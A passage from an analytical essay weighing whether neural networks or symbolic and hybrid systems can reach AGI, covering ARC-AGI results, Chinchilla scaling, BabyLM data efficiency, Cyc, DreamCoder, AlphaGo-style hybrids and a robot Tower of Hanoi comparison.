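To fix this, Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers differed, and combined plans that started from neighbouring positions. A bad move often leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, so looking ahead can expose the mistake. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 15 pieces a side every time. With 17 pieces a side, where voting had again scored zero, it succeeded 80% of the time.

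This result weakens the claim that the 2025 collapses showed a fundamental barrier. The network went from 0% to 100% with the same weights because ordinary code divided up the work differently. The result also partly supports the critics, because the network did not organise the work this well by itself, even when given the method.

### Tests made of new problems

Tests that alter an old puzzle have limited value, since the model may have learned the original too well or not well enough. François Chollet designed his ARC tests to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The tasks require no language or specialist knowledge, only basic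 ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept the format but removed many tasks that almost trivial methods could solve. Its tasks take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and finding a goal among the new abilities the benchmark requires. At each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with them, so trying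 everything lowers the score.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% (2020 contest winner) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 3% (May 2025) | above 90% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The 2020 winner, which was not a language model, searched through combinations of hand-written operations until it found a program that fitted the examples. Neural networks took over in 2024, when one method reached 53.5% by training further on each task's own examples before answering. Language models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so the foundation credits the rise in scores to models that reason before they answer.

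The latest result is in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), where the ARC Prize Foundation gives the model two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the program that shows the model each frame, passes its actions to the game and manages what it can see of the game so far. The lower score comes from a standard harness used for every company's models, and the higher one from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it has available as it works. A long game soon produces more than a model can easily keep in context, because each frame has 4,096 cells.

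The foundation uses the lower score to compare models. The higher score matters more for judging whether a network can learn an unfamiliar game at all, since the weights were the same in both runs. A score of 99.9% would be hard to explain if the network lacked this ability. But changing the code around the network raised its score by 37 points, so, as with Checkers Jumping, it seems to have the ability but to need help organising its work. The code helped by managing memory rather than by supplying rules about the games, so the result isn't much of an argument for symbolic AI.

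Progress has been just as fast on mathematics problems that people find extremely hard. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

### Training for the test

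A high score is good evidence of general ability only if the developers haven't prepared the model for that test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that developers train models towards benchmarks, sometimes with artificial data that closely resembles the tests. They cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, which suggests that the models weren't using that information.

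The ARC Prize Foundation has a similar worry about its own first two tests. It kept the scored tasks private so that models couldn't memorise the answers. But a developer can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, until few of the private tasks are really new to it. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. One clue is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's code for colours, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

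The scores still have some value. Lake and Baroni's small network also learned to generalise from a stream of practice problems, and people prepare for tests too. The important question is how far the skill carries over. The critics have good evidence here, because models that had become good at ARC's grids scored almost zero on ARC's games at first. The rise to 62.7% six months later could mean that models had become better at learning new things, or that they had practised on many similar games. We can't tell which from the score alone. A better check would be to give the same models another unfamiliar kind of test before anyone has had time to train for it.

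### Success half the time

Another reply to the rising scores is that a system that can do a task once may not do it dependably. A system that succeeds half the time will complete ten such tasks in a row about once in a thousand attempts. Dependability matters for AGI in the demanding sense.

How serious errors are depends on whether they are random or repeated. With 14 pieces a side in Checkers Jumping, GPT-5.2 finished only 36% of its runs when it answered each step once, and voting over repeated answers raised that to 100%. Its errors there were more or less random, so repetition could remove them. With 15 pieces a side, it failed every run with or without voting because it kept making the same mistake. Ordinary work often has no simulator to show which kind of error is occurring. In the kiwi problem, for example, a model that reliably subtracts the small kiwis looks as consistent as one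 that reliably gets the answer right.

Different models also largely struggled with different moves in Checkers Jumping. That is mildly encouraging, because one model could catch another's mistakes, but it makes it difficult to predict what any particular model will get wrong. R&D World, a trade magazine, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company is "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and will get there in the next couple of years. But he concedes that today's models are "very jagged", superhuman at writing code but still bad at some things that anyone can do.

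### What the sceptics predicted

Gary Marcus has made the most checkable predictions. In 2022 he argued that scaling, or improving models with more data and computing power, was not a law of nature and would not solve their core problems. He also predicted that GPT-5 would be disappointing, which R&D World counts as a success given the backlash when the model came out. But GPT-5 disappointed relative to very high expectations. It still scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-ability scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

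Marcus said in an October 2025 talk that the benefits of scaling had already begun to fade. The ARC results support him if he meant that larger networks and more text would not be enough, because the gains there came from training models to reason. But if he meant that language models would stop improving much, the scores since then are strong evidence against him. His complaint that models fail on problems unlike those in their training, which goes back to his 1998 copying experiment, has held up better, although training now covers a growing range of problems.

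Marcus now recommends hybrid systems made of specialised parts, and suggests that "maybe we don't need AGI right now". He takes some comfort from Richard Sutton, who has publicly praised his long campaign on the limits of language models. Sutton has doubts about language models too, but he thinks adding hand-crafted symbols is probably a mistake.

Yann LeCun holds that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026). His claim isn't tied to a date, and it is compatible with the possibility that some other kind of neural network might succeed. High scores on unfamiliar games make the claim less plausible, but they can't refute it.

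Chollet's foundation accepts that reasoning models have some ability to handle new problems. But it argued in the ARC-AGI-3 paper that they reason well only in subjects where they have plenty of background knowledge and where answers could be checked exactly during training, and that human reasoning is not limited to particular subjects in this way. It also said that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". Within months, a language model was learning the foundation's games in about as few actions as people need, at least with the more helpful harness. If efficiency means the number of actions, that result is a serious problem for the claim. But the test doesn't count the reasoning between actions or what the model learned beforehand, and a person can learn most of these games in a few minutes.

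## Do neural networks learn efficiently enough?

Language models have already trained on a large part of the internet before they play the ARC-AGI-3 games. Whether that head start should count against them depends on what intelligence is. Chollet designed his tests around a definition under which prior training counts heavily against them.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. The definition allows for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how different the new situations are from the practised ones (generalisation difficulty). Very roughly, each task adds to the score

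skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

Chollet illustrates the point with a lookup table that pairs situations from a video game with good moves. In a new situation, it plays the move stored for the most similar one. With enough entries it could play any video game well, but no number of entries would help it play a game that wasn't in the table. Chollet describes this as "buying" skill with data. He gives the real example of OpenAI Five, a network that beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. It was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

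In 2019 Chollet thought deep networks in general were much like the lookup table. The recent scores on unfamiliar games make that harder to believe. But *ARC-AGI-3* deliberately uses the number of actions to stand for every resource, including data, time and computing power, so a high score doesn't show efficiency in Chollet's full sense.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, says himself that other definitions may be valid. If AGI means competence across most tasks people can do, a system that reached that competence inefficiently would still be AGI. Efficiency would then matter in practice, because data or money might run out before a system got that far.

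### What a bigger network and more text buy

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that developers with more computing power should increase the size of the network and the amount of text in equal proportion. They also fitted a formula for the models' prediction error, or loss. It is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained using these findings. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this fitting method as widely used.

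The original constants were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, and e^(−L) is the typical probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. The first number is a lower limit on the loss, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from using a small network, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text.

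The program Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit their constants had stopped too early, as one of them later confirmed. Those constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, in line with their other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice on balancing model size and the amount of training text holds up.

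The formula shows the effect of increasing both N and D tenfold. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so each row of this table takes about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 14.2% |
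| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.88 | 15.3% |

The first increase lowers the loss by 0.40, the second by 0.18 and the third by 0.08. A tenfold increase in N multiplies the size penalty by about 0.45, and a tenfold increase in D multiplies the data penalty by about 0.43. Each step therefore removes a little over half of the remaining loss above the floor, so the returns shrink quickly but never reach zero.

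I'd be careful with the lower rows. The models behind the formula went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The floor's standard error is 0.03, half the distance between the floor and the last row. Loss is also an average over all tokens, so a small improvement could come from the few tokens that depend on working something out. The formula covers only pretraining, not later training in reasoning.

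It does predict that even an infinitely large network trained on 100 million tokens would have a loss of about 4.3, which means it would typically give the right token a probability of 1.4%. For comparison, a child hears fewer than 100 million words. The prediction is another extrapolation, since the smallest training sets had 5 billion tokens.

### A child's supply of words

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). The language model Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Even though a token is often only part of a word, a child hearing 7 million words a year would need more than half a million years to hear as much text.

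Warstadt and colleagues estimate that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as a child, while Hu, Mueller and colleagues put the figure at 100,000 to a million times in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). Olmo 3 falls between these ranges, at roughly 40,000 times.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a yearly competition to train the best language model on 100 million words or fewer. One of its main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the first year, the best small model scored 85%. Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 84%. On a set of language-understanding tasks, the small model scored 78% and Llama 2 scored 84%, although the small model had the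 advantage of extra training on each task.

So most of English grammar doesn't require trillions of words. In the second year, the winner came within 2.5 points of people on the grammar test. The models did much worse on knowledge of the world. On a test of common sense and physical facts where guessing gives 50%, most scored close to 50% and the best scored 58.4%.

Many of the winners learned grammar by training on the same text dozens of times, and Hu and colleagues found that scores rose with computing power. The organisers therefore limited most entries in 2025 to about ten passes through the text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the link between scores and computing power was much weaker that year and that designs from earlier winners were still hard to beat.

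The models also failed to develop robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that networks develop the mechanism for this only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) still lists in-context learning as an open problem.

In-context learning matters a lot for Chollet's argument because it lets a language model acquire a skill from very little practice, without any change to its weights. If it takes billions of tokens to develop, then the training data gives the model some ability to learn as well as a stock of skills. Adding entries to a lookup table would never produce that ability. Training is still wasteful, because children learn from a few examples after hearing far less language.

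Building knowledge of language into the models didn't reduce their need for data in the 2024 competition. Entries whose teams described them as using a linguistic bias scored about 7 points lower than others, after Hu and colleagues adjusted for the other methods each entry used. New training objectives and better-chosen text both raised scores. This was only one competition with 31 teams, and it tested particular ways of adding linguistic knowledge, so it doesn't rule out better ones.

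### What evolution did beforehand

Defenders of neural networks often reply that the comparison with a child is unfair because a network starts from random numbers, while a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. They argue that pretraining corresponds to both evolution and childhood, so the fair comparison is between a person learning something new and a pretrained model doing the same.

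Chollet accepts part of this. He follows a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space, and his ARC tasks are based on these assumptions. He also thinks innate assumptions make people such efficient learners, because nobody can learn from data without assuming something about it.

But he doubts that evolution could have supplied much knowledge. It adds information to the genes slowly, and only about things that affect survival and stay the same for a very long time. We share most of what it has supplied with other primates. No gene could contain English vocabulary or the rules of chess. The whole human genome would fit in about 750 megabytes, while the weights of the larger Olmo 3 model take up about 64,000 megabytes at two bytes each.

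The reply is stronger if evolution supplied a good way of learning, because a short description can specify a powerful learning method, so the genome's size is no objection. For Chollet, though, innate learning strategies are part of intelligence and shouldn't be subtracted from the human score. If he is right, evolution explains why people learn so efficiently but doesn't show that networks do too.

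Children's sight, touch and conversation, which text-only models lack, can't explain the whole gap either. Hu and colleagues note that blind children learn language largely without trouble, and no BabyLM entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own baselines in 2024.

### Computing power, energy and money

The gap in computing power may be smaller than the gap in data. Choshen and colleagues say that BabyLM models, by some estimates, probably don't use more computation than a child's brain has available. Nobody knows how to measure the brain's computation exactly, so comparing energy use is more reliable.

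A brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to roughly 2,300 kilowatt-hours over 13 years. Olmo 3's training occupied 1,024 graphics processors for about 56 days. If each drew 700 watts, that comes to about 960,000 kilowatt-hours, or some 400 times as much, without counting cooling or failed experiments. The two learned different things, of course. A 13-year-old knows far less mathematics and law than the model but can cook breakfast. A developer can also copy the finished weights to any number of machines, whereas every child has to start again. (Some hybrid systems, including a robot planner, have used much less energy than a neural network on the same narrow task.)

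The cost of using a model has changed faster than any of these comparisons. The ARC Prize Foundation estimated that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per ARC-AGI-1 task in December 2024, when it scored 88%. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for about $12 a task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost-efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. The high price of a new ability is therefore weak evidence that it has to be expensive.

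Better algorithms explain part of the fall. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, where Besiroglu and Erdil also worked, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold improvement a year. Estimates for the price of using a model vary even more. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a given test score had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score.

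Training a network to a given level of ability gets much cheaper each year, but the most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train because developers spend the savings on larger networks and longer training. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training these models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016.

### A network with 7 million parameters

The comparisons so far are mostly about language models, which are only one kind of neural network. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces a very different kind, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only two layers and about 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores were higher than those of most large language models at the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model had less than 0.01% of their parameters.

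The network repeatedly revises a draft solution, using a set of internal numbers as a scratchpad. In the basic version, it updates the scratchpad six times, based on the puzzle, the draft and the scratchpad's current contents, and then updates the draft. It runs this cycle three times in each round, for up to 16 rounds. Reusing the same two layers throughout gives it hundreds of layers' worth of sequential steps. These steps all happen in the internal numbers, unlike those in a chain of thought.

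A version with 5 million parameters, trained on only 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, solved 87% of about 423,000 others. A larger version, with four layers and fewer repetitions, solved only 80%. Jolicoeur-Martineau designed the model to avoid overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples instead of learning a rule. A larger network trained on so few examples overfits more easily.

This is good evidence that the need for so much data and so many parameters comes from how developers build language models, not from neural networks as such. *ARC Prize 2025* gave the work first place among that year's papers. The result is much weaker evidence about general intelligence. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) points out that networks of this type train from scratch on the competition's own tasks, and the network trained on Sudoku can do nothing except solve Sudoku puzzles.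 Large language models have also since passed 90% on both ARC tests. They use data and parameters much less efficiently than the tiny network, but they can do a far wider range of tasks, and AGI would need that breadth.

### Inefficient or unviable?

Neural networks could learn inefficiently and still reach AGI, just as a steam engine that wastes 90% of its fuel can still pull a train if there is enough coal. To show that neural networks are unviable, critics need to name a resource that will run out before the networks reach AGI.

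Data is the best candidate. The last step in the scaling table requires 20 trillion tokens, and the next would require 200 trillion. Many kinds of work leave few written records, and there are no records of situations that haven't happened yet. Chollet cites a study in which 30 million driving situations were not enough to teach a network to drive by plain imitation. If every new field needs that sort of coverage, the amount of data needed for generality will keep growing, because the world keeps producing new fields. Scaling also has an opportunity cost. Chollet has said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models. On that view, the money and talent that went into scaling would have found a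 better method sooner if they had gone into other research.

A defender of neural networks can reply that developers train a model once and then spread the expense over every copy and every user. The scaling law shows diminishing returns but no point where improvement stops. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, so they no longer depend only on text that people have written. BabyLM and the Tiny Recursive Model both show that networks can learn some things from far less data than language models use, so there is probably room to improve. Neither has shown this for general ability, where the improvement matters most.

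I think the critics are right that neural networks use data wastefully, but they haven't shown that this will keep networks from reaching general intelligence. A 40,000-fold gap in data is enormous, and evolution doesn't fully explain it. But results on ARC-AGI-3 already count against the prediction that networks would need dense practice in every new game. The argument from data is most convincing for work where examples are scarce and no program can check the answers, because a model then has too little to read and no easy way to practise.

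## What have symbolic and hybrid systems achieved?

Hand-written rules need no training examples. If people could write down most of what an educated adult knows, a symbolic system could do without the trillions of words used to train language models. Researchers tried for decades to write this knowledge down, and one of the first obstacles they met was in the logic itself.

### Why purely symbolic systems stalled

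In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program to choose its actions by proving that they would reach its goal. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and then makes a call. To complete the proof, they had to add a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Without such a premise, it doesn't follow logically that things stay as they were. A programmer might have to write one for each combination of an action and a fact that can change, so a household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts to keep track of could need 100,000. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

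Most planning programs now avoid the frame problem, the need to specify everything an action leaves unchanged, by assuming that an action changes only what its description says it changes. The description also lists what must be true beforehand. For moving a block, the description only has to say that nothing may be on top of the block or its destination, and that afterwards the block is in the new place and the old place is free.

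This assumption works well on a tidy table, but it is false if the robot's arm knocks over the tower next to the block. A programmer can add that side effect, then another for a wobbly table, but the list has no obvious end. People ignore nearly everything that doesn't matter without considering it first, and nobody has managed to write down how they do it.

Symbolic systems were also brittle, meaning they failed outright on cases their authors hadn't thought of. By the early 1980s, expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) could do very well in a narrow field, such as diagnosing one group of diseases, but were useless just outside it. The computer scientist Doug Lenat thought they lacked common sense, and that people would have to write it into them.

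### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat, whose earlier program Eurisko had revised its own rules of thumb, started Cyc in 1984. The samples that Lenat (1995) gives are almost comically obvious. You have to be awake to eat. If you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Writers leave such facts out because their readers already know them, so Lenat didn't think a machine could get them from books. (Large language models have since picked up a good deal of common sense from text anyway.)

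Writing rules by hand was only supposed to be the first stage of Cyc. Lenat predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would start learning by reading and by running its own scientific experiments, according to a summary by the essayist Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025). In 1986, Lenat estimated that the work would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

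In *Cyc*, Liu puts the final total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour matched Lenat's higher estimate but produced about 60 times as many rules as he had expected to need, although the two counts may not define a rule in the same way. Nobody knew how many rules would be enough, and Cyc never reached the stage at which it would learn by itself. These problems stopped it more than the price of each rule, which was only about $7.

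Cyc did some useful work. Its company, Cycorp, sold services to pay for the knowledge base and had 54 employees besides Lenat in 2005, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005). MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a later case in which Cyc spotted possible insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. But the article also reports that Cycorp's staff first had to interview each customer's experts and go through its documents.

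Liu concludes that Cyc has still shown no evidence of general intelligence, and partly blames the company's secrecy. Because of that secrecy, outsiders could rarely test the system, which makes its failure harder to interpret. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) also suggests that Cyc's approach may have failed to spread because the system was closed. Wolfram (2023), who never managed to use Cyc, calls it "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* and thinks it showed the need for frameworks that go beyond logic.

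The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics "is almost surely a bad idea", because everyday rules have so many exceptions. Cyc, for instance, used the rule that people love their children to conclude that seeing your child would make you smile, but some people don't love their children.

In defence of Cyc, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) claims that it had overcome the usual trade-off between a rich logic and a fast one, and that it could document the source of every step in a long argument. This may well be true, but Lenat founded Cyc. Defenders can also point out that Cyc's $200 million over 40 years is $5 million a year, far less than a single leading language model costs, so nobody has tried symbolic AI on that scale. The point about money is fair, but Cyc grew from about 1 million rules in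 1994 to more than 24 million in 2017 without any leap in ability that outsiders could see, while language models improved measurably with each increase in scale, even when they were small.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* draws a general lesson from such failures. It argues that building researchers' understanding of a problem into a program helps at first, but that a simpler method that can use more computing power later overtakes it. Chess programs full of human strategy lost to programs that searched further ahead, and much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computers get faster.

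The essay criticizes hand-written knowledge, not symbolic methods in general, though supporters of neural networks often cite it as a reason to make networks ever bigger. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched through a tree of legal moves, which is a symbolic method, and used no neural network. The essay's lesson counts heavily against Cyc but much less against a planner or a logic prover, which contains hardly any knowledge of a particular subject and gets better with more computing power.

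Another objection is that some researchers can't wait for the long run. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American about a task in which a program answers questions about a scene, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her hybrid, which uses a network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them, needs a tenth as many, and it still reaches 92% with 7,000. Sutton could accept this result, since he grants that built-in structure helps early on. But in robotics, where a real or simulated robot needs time to produce each example, that early period could last many years.

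### DreamCoder, a system that builds its own concepts

Cyc's developers wrote its concepts themselves. In program synthesis, a computer searches for a program that fits some examples. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a program synthesis system that also invents new concepts as it works. In one type of task, the system is given the example of "Alan Turing" becoming "A.T." and has to find a program that will turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H."

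Searching for a program is hard because there are so many possible programs. If there are b plausible functions to choose from at each step and the program has d steps, the search has to cover roughly b^d programs. In DreamCoder's starting language, one program for sorting a list needs 32 function calls, and brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it. In the language DreamCoder built, sorting takes five calls, and the search takes less than ten minutes. If each step had ten plausible functions, the search would cover roughly 10^32 programs in the starting language and 100,000 in the new one.

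DreamCoder learns by repeating a cycle with three phases:

- **Waking.** A neural network looks at the examples and estimates which functions the solution is likely to use. The system tries programs in order of probability and checks each one against the examples. It prefers the program with the highest value of P(examples | program) × P(program | library). The first factor is how well the program explains the examples, and the second is higher for programs that are short in the current language.
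- **Abstraction.** The system rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms, looking for pieces they have in common. It adds a piece to its library if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together. From a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts 1 from every number, it extracts "map", which applies any function to every item.
- **Dreaming.** The system makes up new problems by running random programs from its library, solves them, and trains the network on those solutions and on its earlier ones. It needs the invented problems because a typical set of 100 to 200 real ones is too small to train a network.

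A better library makes d smaller and a better network makes b smaller. The concepts also build on each other. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort the list.

On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. When given the additional computing time that the competition allowed, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best entrant's 82.4%, even though the competition supplied a different hand-made library for each problem and DreamCoder used a single library that it had learned. In another test, it learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, including Newton's law of gravitation, after inventing the basics of vector algebra. People had chosen the laws and generated clean numbers for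 each one, so, unlike a physicist, DreamCoder never had to work out what to measure.

DreamCoder is good evidence that a system can learn readable symbols from very few examples, at least where a short, exact program exists. It is much weaker evidence of a route to AGI. It learned one subject at a time, and when it started with almost no built-in knowledge, it needed about a year of processor time to reinvent the basics of functional programming from 20 introductory exercises. Ellis and colleagues doubt that starting from so little is the best way to build AI, and recommend building in more knowledge. They also say that common sense and natural language will need "much more innovation".

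### Networks that guide search and proof

DreamCoder is already a hybrid, since a neural network guides its search. The most famous system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, too many for any computer to search. AlphaGo used networks to judge positions and pick promising moves, and searched only the lines of play that followed from those moves. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

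Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, much as Sutton would recommend, but it kept the rules of Go and the search. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) tested what the search contributed. The full system had a rating of 5,185 on the scale that chess and Go players use, and the network alone had 3,055. With that gap, the network alone would almost never beat the full system.

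In AlphaGeometry, also from DeepMind, the symbolic part does most of the proving. A deduction engine uses fixed rules to work out everything that follows from a diagram. If this doesn't produce the proof, a language model suggests adding something to the diagram, and the engine tries again. For example, to help prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model might suggest marking the midpoint of the third side and joining it to the opposite corner. The engine can then show that the two halves match.

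Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* that a symbolic engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the engine and a neural network together solved 25. The network had learned from about 100 million artificial theorems and proofs that the engine generated.

DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A neural network proposes steps and Lean rejects the invalid ones, so invalid steps waste time but can't end up in a finished proof. Reinforcement learning trains the network to favor the kinds of steps that led to complete proofs.

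### Olympiad proofs with and without Lean

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved another. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal standard and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

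A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits.

The two years had different problems, and the later models benefited from another year of research, so this isn't a controlled comparison of methods. But the results do refute the claim that a network needs a formal prover to reason at this level. Supporters of symbolic methods can reply that nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they trained these models, and that formal checking may have played some part. Their better argument is that people had to read the 2025 proofs to find out whether they were right, whereas Lean had checked AlphaProof's. That difference hardly matters for six problems with known solutions,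 but it would matter a lot for a new proof hundreds of pages long.

### Language models that write code

In the hybrids most people now use, a language model writes a program and ordinary software runs it. An early example is the Program-Aided Language model, or PAL, which translates a question into Python code, runs it, and turns the result back into words.

This prevents arithmetic errors but not misreadings of the problem. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, Python would get the arithmetic right, but a model that misreads the small kiwis as not counting would still write code to subtract them. Lenat and Marcus found a more extreme case when they asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate into Cyc's language a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object.

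Newer models are much better at translating tasks into formal problems. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that handles images and text gathers the facts relevant to a household task and writes them as a formal planning problem, which a symbolic planner then solves. This succeeded 94.5 to 99.5% of the time on one simulated benchmark and 90.3 to 97.8% on another, depending on the model. A small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger one without it. However, simulated households suit a planner well because actions in them have definite effects.

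### The Tufts robot

In 2026, the comparison supporters of hybrids cite most is from Tufts University. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a hybrid with π0 on the Tower of Hanoi, played with blocks by a simulated robot arm. π0 is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. One version of π0 received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", and the other received an optimal plan, one step at a time.

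| | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (new to all) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

π0 learned from 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block and never saw a complete game. Its training took 34 minutes, while each version of π0 took more than a day and a half and used nearly 80 times as much energy. These figures leave out the original training of π0, which happened before the study. In absolute terms the amounts are small, since 68.5 megajoules is only about 19 kilowatt-hours.

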